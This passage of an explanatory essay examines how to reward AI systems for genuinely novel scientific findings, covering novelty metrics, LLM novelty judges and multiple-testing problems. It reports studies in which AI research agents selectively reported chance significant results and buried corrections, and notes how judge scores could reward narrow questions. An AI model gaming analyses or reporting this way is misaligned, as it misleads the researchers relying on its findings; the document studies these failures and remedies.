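Highly cited papers also have many similar papers around them because later researchers built on them. One of the "non-novel" examples is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind modern language models. It was highly original, and the similar papers came afterwards. The test therefore partly measures how much later work a paper has inspired. An AI's new finding has inspired none yet, so the results give little evidence about whether the score would recognise it as new. Wang and colleagues acknowledge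 that their non-novel papers may have been too easy to tell apart from the novel ones. They defend the choice by defining novelty as how little others have studied similar ideas.

A finding can score highly by that definition without being the first, because the score hardly changes when only one person has made the discovery before. Suppose the AI repeats the result of one obscure paper whose other neighbours are all about 0.30 away. The distance to that paper is almost zero, but ND is an average over 50 papers, so it falls only from 0.30 to 0.294. If the surrounding papers have ND values near 0.25, the copy still scores close to 100.

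Scoring novelty by how far a text is from earlier papers can undervalue real discoveries. An abstract reporting that a drug prevents dementia would resemble hundreds of abstracts about drugs that failed to do so, because they share nearly all their vocabulary. A meaningless combination of topics may be far from every earlier paper and so score highly. Distance can help an AI find neglected questions, but the AI has to compare claims to learn whether someone has already answered them.

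### Thousands of expert ratings

A better test needs labels that don't depend on publication dates or citations. The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, which began in September 2025, collected such labels from experts. According to RAND's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*, the organisers built a comparison set from over 40,000 expert raters and close to 38,000 publications, and judged each entry by how accurately it matched the experts' novelty scores. Thirty research teams took part (Anajama, 2026, *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*).

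*AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026) describes an AI that analyses studies, reconstructs the current state of research and derives a novelty score from it. This score is closer to what a trainer needs than a measure of distance is, because it takes into account what researchers knew before a paper appeared. The team, from the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, won £300,000 to develop its method further.

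Winning shows only that the method matched the experts better than its rivals did, and it may still have matched them poorly. Disagreement among the experts also limits how high any entry can score. If two experts' scores for the same papers correlated at 0.3, even a perfect measure of what the scores have in common would correlate at only about 0.55 with one expert's scores.

Gupta and Pruthi also showed that experts who rate novelty without searching for a source can miss close copies. A checker trained to match such ratings could learn the same mistakes. The Jülich team also defines novelty as how far a study advances scientific knowledge, so a paper that confirms a known result with much better evidence might reasonably get a high score.

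The challenge rated whole papers, Wang and colleagues tested abstracts, and Gupta and Pruthi tested proposals. Authors usually state a paper's main contribution explicitly, but a pattern found in a table may match only one line in a paper about something else. Retrieval rates for patterns could therefore be lower than those measured so far. To test this, a trainer could collect published results from tables and supplements, restate them in the form an AI would report, and count how many the checker traces to their source.

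### DeepMind's crystals

Two disputes over announced discoveries show that even a good search can leave it unclear whether a finding is new. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising candidates for synthesis. Duplicates are much easier to find here than in most fields, because a program can compare a proposed crystal with databases of known ones.

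The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the stable candidates in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were all three of novel, credible and useful, and considered many to be trivial variations on known compounds. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals.

Both sides can be right. Replacing one element in a known crystal with a chemically similar one gives a structure that no database contains, but a chemist could have predicted it. Such a structure resembles the redundant pattern (d), which adds blood type to a known link between smoking and lung disease. The independent experiments are good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be correct, but they don't resolve the complaint about novelty, because a trivial variation can be as real as a surprising one.

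### Anthropic's enzyme system

The dispute over Anthropic's viral DNA pattern centers on unpublished work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a search of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. One family, found in very large viruses that infect bacteria, sits beside a partner gene and a long series of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long.

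Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), and Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner. A careless reviewer could have found the earlier papers on the enzyme and rejected the whole finding. Comparing each part with the literature separately would have led the reviewer to accept the repeats as new, because the rival account of them was unpublished.

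That account comes from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account. He told CNN that his work described "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's description implies.

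Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Yoon and colleagues add that records of the agents' sessions show Claude reading the DNA directly and noticing the odd repeats. These records are good evidence that Claude did not simply retrieve the answer during the run, but weaker evidence about what guided the search beforehand. The researchers chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, and Recul quotes an outside biologist who noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

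Claude could have found the repeats without any help from Mestre's work and still not have been first. The finding would be a rediscovery if Mestre's drafts describe the same thing, but outsiders can't yet compare the two because the drafts are unpublished.

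## Asking a language model whether a finding is new

A literature search can miss earlier work at every step. A trainer could instead ask a language model whether the finding is new. A novelty judge is a model prompted or trained to answer that question. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of idea-generating systems typically write their own judge and rarely test its design.

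### Scoring one idea or choosing between two

A pointwise judge reads one idea and returns a verdict, such as "novel" or 4 out of 5. A pairwise judge reads two ideas and picks the more novel one.

The pointwise format suits a reward because every finding gets a score as soon as it arrives, but the judge has to decide how new a finding must be to count as new. The pairwise format avoids that decision because it only ranks findings. If a judge compares "pregnant patients are female" with "bills rise with length of stay", one may win even though both are trivial. Ranking 100 patterns this way would also mean judging 4,950 pairs, each at least twice with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever idea comes first. Judging each new pattern against a few reference patterns whose status is known would take fewer comparisons.

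Asking a language model is appealing largely because it is cheap. In the cheapest pointwise setting that Sternlicht and colleagues tried with Claude Opus 4.6, judging 299 ideas three times each cost $2.43, or less than a cent per idea. A judge that ran its own literature searches cost about 26 cents per idea.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Testing a judge requires ideas whose novelty is already known. Sternlicht and colleagues took theirs from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They had a language model extract passages in which reviewers of 2026 submissions praised or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with 47. They kept 154 accepted, highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed, and 145 rejected, low-rated papers with the opposite pattern. The six judge models,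 which had all finished training before the submission deadline, read the abstracts with the experimental results removed.

These papers come from opposite ends of the ratings, so they should be easy to tell apart, and a judge could do well by recognising good papers even if it could not recognise new ideas.

With the same pointwise prompt, the judges applied very different thresholds. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4 rejected 85 of the 154 original papers and accepted 10 of the 145 unoriginal ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 26 of the original papers and accepted 32 of the unoriginal ones. A trainer who switched from one judge to the other would change how many findings earned a reward, even if the findings stayed the same.

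For a second test, the researchers replaced the unoriginal papers with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only a research area and one attempt at a novel idea. They assumed that each of these ideas was less novel than any of the 154 praised papers. To check this, a computer science professor spent about five hours judging 30 pairs without being told which idea was machine-written. These included 25 pairs on which Claude Opus 4.6 had disagreed with the assumed label or failed to decide. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel. One expert can't confirm every label, but wrong labels should have been most common among those 25.

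In the pairwise tests, each judge saw a pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea with more votes won. A three-three split was a tie and counted as a failure. The standard prompt defined novelty and warned against crediting haphazard combinations of common methods. Another prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. A third simply asked which idea was novel. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right:

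| Judge | Two human ideas, standard prompt | Human and generated, standard prompt | Human and generated, reviewers mentioned | Human and generated, "which is novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
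| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. This instability doesn't depend on the labelling assumption, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed by only six points. On human ideas, the same change in wording shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by about seven points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21, so a test on human ideas alone would have given little warning.

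Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the generated idea in only 25% of the pairs and tied on 35%, so its score of 39.6% doesn't mean it did worse than guessing. It had also written the generated ideas.

Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score shows that a judge can separate the two groups completely, but mentioning reviewers may turn the task into spotting the idea that came from a real paper. The researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, to remove differences in writing style. The effect remained, and GPT-5.4's gap between the two prompts grew to 68 points. A judge may still recognise real papers from their content, for example because their methods are more specific. A trainer could use this prompt honestly only for a pair in which exactly one finding was already known to be novel.

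Instability also affects comparisons between AI systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 against its own, it gave Opus 38% of the wins under one prompt wording and 67% under another. Some verdicts will change when two ideas are about equally novel, but here the changes reversed which system looked more creative.

### More searching and more thinking

Sternlicht and colleagues also gave the judges five related abstracts for each idea. The largest significant gain in pairwise accuracy was 16 points, and several judges did not improve. Reducing the models' reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most seven points and sometimes raised it.

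The retrieved abstracts could make a judge underrate or overrate an idea's novelty. Reviewers had praised one paper for combining two known methods in a new way. GPT-5.4 agreed until it read separate papers on each method, then dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another case, it correctly judged a generated idea about taste and smell to be a mixture of familiar parts, but called it novel after reading five abstracts that didn't contain the whole idea. GPT-5.4 was instructed to judge novelty relative to the supplied papers, so a better prompt might prevent some of these errors.

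Two more elaborate judges, the facet-matching checker that Shahid, Radensky and colleagues had built and the judge from The AI Scientist, also did poorly. The researchers compared them using macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score is high only if the judge gives the label to most of the ideas that deserve it and to few others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the cheapest simple prompt beat both judges by 8 to 29 points. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited searches of a preprint archive, scored 78 on the set with generated ideas, which was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard retrieval, and it cost ten times as much.

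### Judges and experts prefer different questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports signs that a judge's errors are not random, which makes them matter more for training. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Other models read the earlier papers behind each question and proposed five alternatives. Two judges then scored the reconstructed question and the alternatives from 0 to 3 on qualities such as originality and non-obviousness.

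When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases. When they saw all six questions together, this rose to 49.1%. Two experts then compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which:

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
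|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' high rates are weaker evidence of bias towards machine-written text than they seem, because one question from the authors competed with the best of five. If all six were equally good and no two tied, one of the five would come first 83% of the time, so an unbiased judge could reach Gemini's 82%. But if the questions were equally good, an expert who doesn't share the judge's errors should choose each side about equally often, and the first expert strongly preferred the authors' questions. The second expert's preference, 28 to 19, could easily be chance.

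The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers the model had read. When asked about this directly, the judges rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that narrowness accounts for much of the disagreement. The first expert's choices matched these narrowness verdicts in 72% and 76% of cases, compared with 22% and 28% for the judges' verdicts on non-obviousness. For the second expert, the match rose only from 40% to 46% with Gemini and from 34% to 50% with DeepSeek.

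This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that always picked the authors' question would have matched the experts in 78% and 56% of cases, more often than either judge's narrowness verdicts did. In a more direct test, the researchers changed the instructions for Gemini 3.1 Pro until its broadest questions were, on average, as broad as the authors'. The experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of cases, so narrowness can explain only part of their preference.

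In the same experiment, the originality scores Gemini gave its own questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3 as the questions became broader. An AI rewarded with those scores during training would have an incentive to ask narrower questions, and the experts had already complained that the questions were too narrow.

### Scores that stay near the middle

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tests whether language models can rate the novelty of ideas on a scale. Its benchmark, RINoBench, has 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, each with a score from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative") based on the paper's reviews. The benchmark excludes papers whose reviewers disagreed by more than one point. Seven models scored 277 of the ideas after reading the titles and abstracts of related papers.

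The best model, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, lower than the 18.5 or so expected from picking scores at random. No model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had scored 1, and the models mostly gave 3s and 4s. The most accurate models were off from the reviewers' score by an average of 0.93 points, while answering 3 every time would have been off by 0.86.

The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5 covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. It seems to have identified the right points but not weighed them as the reviewers did.

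These studies all draw on computer science. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and its material is closer to patterns in data. The researchers took the central puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints, had 26 language models propose hypotheses, and asked the preprints' authors to rate five of the hypotheses from 1 to 9. The final dataset has 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

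None of the three language-model judges' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The judges' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists often gave very low ones. The judges also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than those in the preprints. DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine-written ones an average of 7.30 and the preprint ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. This gap doesn't prove bias, because the scientists never rated their own hypotheses, and an untested proposal may really be more unusual than one that somebody chose to study.

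### Training a judge on scientists' choices

Bao and colleagues then used the ratings to train their own judge, starting from a 14-billion-parameter model. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairs and trained the model to give a higher score, r, to the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher. The method assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores:

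P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, and a difference of 0.8 raises it to 69%. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the scientists' choices, giving extra weight to pairs whose ratings were far apart.

On pairs kept out of training, the biology judge agreed with the scientist about which hypothesis was more novel 69% of the time, and the social science judge did so 64% of the time. Most existing measures were close to 50%. General-purpose models did better when asked to compare two hypotheses directly, at 53 to 61%, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way. Across novelty, feasibility and probability, the trained judges beat the strongest alternatives by up to 27% in relative terms, or 14 percentage points on average.

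This is the best result so far for a novelty judge outside computer science, but the biology judge still gets nearly a third of its pairs wrong. The researchers point out that the result exceeds the 61% agreement between pairs of conference reviewers, but those were different people comparing whole papers, so the figure is only a rough benchmark. The scientists also didn't have to search for earlier work before rating novelty, so the judge learned what seems new to a specialist.

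### Experts disagree too

Defenders of novelty judges can reply that no judge should be expected to match experts who disagree with each other. The two RQ-Bench experts agreed on only 60% of their comparisons. In Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, three doctoral students rated 20 ideas for novelty relative to a wider literature. Their ratings correlated at only 0.143 with each other, while a language model's ratings correlated at 0.504 with their average. With so little agreement among the students, even a perfect judge would be expected to reach only about 0.58, so the model did well. But with only 20 ideas, the model's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

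*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for 91 ideas. The judge's scores differed from those of individual experts by 1.70 points on average, and the experts' scores differed from each other by 1.73. But as the RINoBench figures show, a judge can achieve a small average error by giving every idea the same middling score, which does not distinguish any idea from another.

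Newer models may be better. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger judges agreed more with experts. On 72 ideas, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, slightly above the experts' 0.57 with each other. These figures average six dimensions, so they don't show how well it judges novelty alone. GPT-6 Astra is more recent than any model in the instability study. Newer models in that study were not always more stable, since GPT-5.4 was much more sensitive to the wording than GPT-5.2.

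The replies weaken the case that language model judges are worse than people at assessing novelty. They do less to address the result that a judge's verdicts depend on the prompt's wording. A judge can agree with experts under one prompt and reverse half its verdicts under another. A trainer has no expert labels for a new finding, and so can't use them to choose between prompts.

### From research ideas to patterns in data

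Most of this evidence concerns proposals without results. Sternlicht and colleagues removed the results from their abstracts, RINoBench describes only problems, aims and methods, and RQ-Bench contains questions. In a data search, the result is often the only new part. Many researchers may have asked whether the drug in pattern (f) affects dementia, so a judge that scores novelty by how unfamiliar the question is could reject (f) even if nobody had found a lower rate of dementia before. Bao and colleagues' hypotheses do predict outcomes, so the low correlations in that study are the most relevant warning.

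The apparent preference for narrow questions probably matters even more for patterns, because adding a condition is enough to narrow a pattern. A judge may rate "smokers with blood type A, admitted on Tuesdays, have more lung disease" as original, so the trainer should run the redundancy test before asking the judge.

The few direct tests on data patterns give mixed results. Chen, Liu and Yang's judge agreed well with experts, but it was given all the information it needed. Asking a model directly whether results were surprising worked less well in AutoDiscovery.

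The reasons for calling a pattern old are also easier to check than the reasons for calling a research idea old. The models in RINoBench gave better reasons than scores, so a trainer could ask the judge to name the definition, billing rule or earlier study that makes a pattern old, and withhold the reward only if a second check confirmed it. If the judge could name nothing, the pattern could still be old, because the judge may not know the earlier study.

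The trainer would need to test any such judge on patterns whose status is already known, including truisms, reworded published findings, and results from studies that appeared after the judge was trained. The trainer should also word each question in several equivalent ways and count how often the verdict changes. If rewording changes as many verdicts as it did for GPT-5.4, the reward will depend more on the prompt than on the finding.

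## Why a search for surprises collects chance findings

Filters based on background models, changes in belief, literature searches or novelty judges all favour claims that nobody expected. People usually have good reasons for their expectations, so the claims that pass these filters are less likely to be true than the ones removed. A trainer who rewards surprise therefore needs stronger statistical evidence than one who rewards any supported pattern.

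### When true hypotheses are rare

Suppose an AI tests 10,000 hypotheses and accepts those with p below 0.05. A false hypothesis then has a 5% chance of passing. Suppose also that a true one has an 80% chance, which statisticians call the test's power. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, then:

share of significant results that are true = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × error rate)

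| Tested hypotheses that are true | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of significant results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The test is equally good in every row, and only the quality of the hypotheses changes. A search that avoids expected patterns tests hypotheses like those in the lower rows.

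Surprising negative results have the same problem. Suppose 95% of the hypotheses that a model predicts will hold are true. Out of 1,000, the test misses 190 of the 950 true ones and correctly finds no support for about 48 of the 50 false ones. About four-fifths of the surprising negative results are therefore real associations that the test missed.

Pattern (e), the low readmission rate among Tuesday patients with blood type B, shows that a pattern with a p-value of 0.02 can still be unlikely to be real. Even if the true rate is exactly the 10% observed, the count is only about 24 times as likely as under the hospital's overall rate of 15%. A doctor who initially gave the pattern a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real should now give it about 2%.

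A single test on held-out data, with the same power and error rate, raises the share of true results from 14% to 72% in the third row, but only from 1.6% to 20% in the fourth.

### Counting the tests

Four blood types and seven weekdays make 28 groups of patients. Even if neither blood type nor weekday affects readmission, the chance that at least one group has a p-value of 0.02 or lower is about 43%. The simplest remedy for this multiple testing problem is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and so turns 0.02 into 0.56. Holm's version is slightly less strict, multiplying the smallest p-value by 28, the next smallest by 27, and so on, until a corrected result is no longer significant.

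These corrections also remove real findings. To correct for all 1,770 pairs of columns in the hospital's table, the AI would have to accept only p-values below about 0.00003. A real association with an 80% chance of passing at 0.05 would have an 8% chance of passing at that level.

The corrections also require a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data. An adaptive search has no such list. Suppose the AI notices that few Tuesday patients return, checks each of the four blood types among those patients, and reports a pattern for type B. It has run only a few tests, but if Thursdays had looked unusual, it would have checked the blood types among Thursday patients instead. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the AI might have reported if the data had been different, including those it never ran.

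### Why held-out data wear out

A held-out set avoids this problem the first time a trainer uses it, because the AI chose its pattern without seeing those rows. The protection weakens with each use, because every reward gives the AI a little information about the rows, even if it never sees them. If the AI submits 20 worthless patterns, we expect one to pass. If it learns which one passed, it can submit variants of that pattern, for example by leaving out patients admitted in December. Most of these will pass too, because the test uses nearly the same patients.

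Cynthia Dwork and five co-authors analysed this problem in 2015 in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They proposed limiting how much each answer reveals about the data, for instance by adding random noise. A held-out set can then support many more questions, but the answers are less precise and the number of questions is still limited.

Researchers often preregister, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data, to guard against choosing an analysis to fit the results. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, stress that this works only if the data do not yet exist. A language model may have read papers about a public dataset. If one of those papers reported a chance finding from the full table, the model could propose it again, and the held-out rows would seem to confirm it because they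 were part of the data that produced it.

Thomas and colleagues address a related problem that arises when a language model produces the data. The hospital might use a model to read doctors' notes for signs of dementia, and someone could reword the prompt until the drug in pattern (f) looked protective. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In two tasks where the true answer was known, this would have stopped 74% and 73% of the false results that such tinkering produced.

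### What agents report when there is nothing to find

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether current AI agents select significant results. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured after six and 12 months. The programme affected none of them. The researchers asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the analysis.

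A single analysis chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. An agent could reach the lowest of these rates with a simple search, since testing all 18 outcomes once and reporting the best would give a significant result about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. To reach 98%, it would have to pick the best of about 76 independent tests.

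The same thing happened with real data. The researchers took three published economics studies and either shuffled who had received the treatment or added an imaginary treatment, so there was no real effect to find. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97% of 102 such datasets.

The individual analyses were mostly sound. When the researchers took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written in a companion experiment and ran them on new data with no effects, 4.1 to 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance. The error came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it.

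The earlier prompt asked for a finding, but agents can also report chance patterns when they are free to conclude that there is nothing to find. Agents had that option in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026). Each received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and judged whether its forecasts would beat the historical average. In 110 samples with no predictable pattern, four agents said their forecasts would beat it in 16 to 44% of cases. A conventional test with Holm's correction found a pattern in 8% of the same samples.

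Liu then added a sentence to the instructions telling the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. The table shows how often three of the agents reported success with and without this sentence. Two of them, Sol and Terra, repeated the original task for this comparison.

| Agent | No real pattern | No real pattern, with the rule | Weak real pattern | Weak real pattern, with the rule |
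|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Adding the sentence takes little effort and improves results, at least for Opus. If one dataset in ten contained a real pattern, the share of Opus's positive reports that were correct would rise from about 19% to 63%. Sol, however, became so cautious that it found almost nothing. The conventional test detected the weak pattern in 56% of samples, so an agent's judgment of whether a result meets a 5% standard is a poor substitute for calculating it.

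Instructions can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates. In Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code ran 20 independent analyses of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, 10% of the runs concluded that it does. When the prompt told the agent to look for supporting results, 90% reached that conclusion, although the estimates were essentially unchanged. A trainer should therefore have a program draw the conclusion from the estimates, using a rule fixed in advance.

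### Agents that correct themselves

Many agents mention multiple testing in their reports. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as their answer, and they mentioned the correction in the opening of the report for at most a quarter of significant findings.

The agents' corrections for the number of analyses are also unreliable. In 1994 the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with fast-food employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the original data and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Sol found that employment had risen in New Jersey, with a p-value of 0.027. It counted 26 analyses and corrected for them with Holm's method,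 which raised the p-value to 0.70. When it repeated the task on random parts of the data, it counted from 6 to 194 analyses, and in at least a quarter of these repeats it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26.

On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 analyses, and its choice did not depend measurably on the results. But it reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another. It also named Card and Krueger's paper in 19% of its repeats, which shows how easily a model can recognise a public dataset.

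### Replaying the agent

An agent can't reliably count the analyses it might have reported, but a trainer can reset it and watch what it does with slightly different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value directly:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with a p-value, u.
2. The trainer draws many random subsamples, each perhaps a tenth of the data, and runs the agent's saved program on all of them. This is quick because the agent doesn't have to choose anything.
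3. The trainer sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is u or lower, and unfavourable ones, where it is higher.
4. A fresh copy of the agent starts from the original prompt on each of several hundred subsamples. The trainer records how often it chooses the same analysis again.

If a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent repeats its choice, and a₀ is the share of unfavourable ones, then:

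corrected p = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the probability of a p-value as low as u among the datasets on which the agent would have reported this analysis. If the results don't influence the choice, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. Suppose the AI chooses pattern (e) again in 20% of the favourable subsamples, but in only 1% of the others. Its p-value of 0.02 then becomes 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0098), or about 0.29.

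In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna repeated its analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. Correcting for this raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043, and Sol's rose from 0.027 to 0.053. Both corrections are far smaller than Sol's other correction, because these agents often chose the same analysis whatever the results were.

Selection was much stronger in the simulated trials, where GPT-6-Luna typically chose its analysis about 19 times as often when the result looked good as it did overall. The correction, which doesn't require a theory of how the agent searches, reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1% with 640 replays per dataset. On the three real studies, it reduced the rate from 97% to 5.9% with 240 replays per dataset.

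The guarantee behind them depends on several conditions:

- The agent must select in much the same way on a small subsample as on the full data.
- It must choose the same analysis often enough for the trainer to estimate how often.
- It must describe its analysis accurately and recognise when two analyses match.
- The rows must be independent, or fall into independent groups that the trainer can keep together. The method does not cover time series such as weekly influenza counts.

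The second condition is the hardest to meet in an open-ended search. Even with only 18 outcomes, 19 of the 99 usable analyses never reappeared in any replay, so the method gave no estimate for them and treated them as not significant. An AI that can choose among thousands of patterns in a hospital table might almost never repeat itself. The correction therefore suits an agent with a fairly narrow question better than one told to find something interesting.

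The replay test also takes a lot of computation. Replaying the agent 240 times for each of 500 hypotheses would take 120,000 runs, and in some of the experiments choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. The test also misses real effects. When the researchers added a true rise in employment of 6.2 percentage points, it detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets. Running the agent's own program on a new dataset of the same size would have detected one 67.9% of the time. A trainer who can get fresh data should therefore use them, and use replays only when a dataset can't be extended.

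### Fixing each analysis before the next batch of data

A trainer can keep fresh data available by releasing a dataset in batches. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this Lock Before Reveal. The agent must commit to its analysis before it sees the results in the next batch. Those results then count as evidence, and the agent can use them to improve its analysis of later batches only.

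They tested the rule on simulated experiments built from real databases, including customer reviews and motor racing results. A random half of the customers, drivers or other units received an imaginary treatment with no effect. Eleven language models looked for background information, such as a customer's past purchases, that would make the estimate of the treatment's effect more precise. Each model analysed 240 experiments under each condition.

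When the models saw the results for the full experiment after every attempt, they reported false effects in 9.6 to 12.5% of experiments, compared with 5.4 to 7.9% under the locking rule. The nominal rate was 5%, but the first analysis, before any search, had an average rate of 7.5%. Searching therefore added about four percentage points, and the rule removed them. When the researchers applied the analyses proposed under the rule to the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose to 8.8 to 12.1%. Since the proposed analyses were the same, the rule's protection came from the order of events.

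These rates are far below the 54 to 98% in the employment trials because the models had much less freedom. They could choose what to adjust for, but the outcome and the comparison were fixed. The rule matters more in an open search for patterns, where the models have more freedom.

The alternative is to search some batches and test on the rest. In a comparison by He and colleagues, this approach used the first three of ten batches for the search and the other seven to estimate the effect. Their locking method gave confidence intervals 17 to 19% narrower because it used every batch in the estimate.

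The hospital could release its admissions in ten batches of 2,000. If the AI noticed pattern (e) in the first batch, it would have to write down the exact groups and outcome before seeing the second. But each batch would contain only about 29 Tuesday patients with blood type B, too few to show whether the pattern is real, so the trainer would need to combine several batches.

### Adding up evidence with e-values

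Ordinary p-values are awkward to combine in a search that can stop at any time, because an AI that keeps collecting data until p falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed even if there is no effect. E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a score that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect, like the payout on a fair £1 bet. Someone who starts with £1 and keeps reinvesting the winnings in fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So the AI can stop and report a finding when the product of successive e-values reaches 20, with an error rate of at most 5%.

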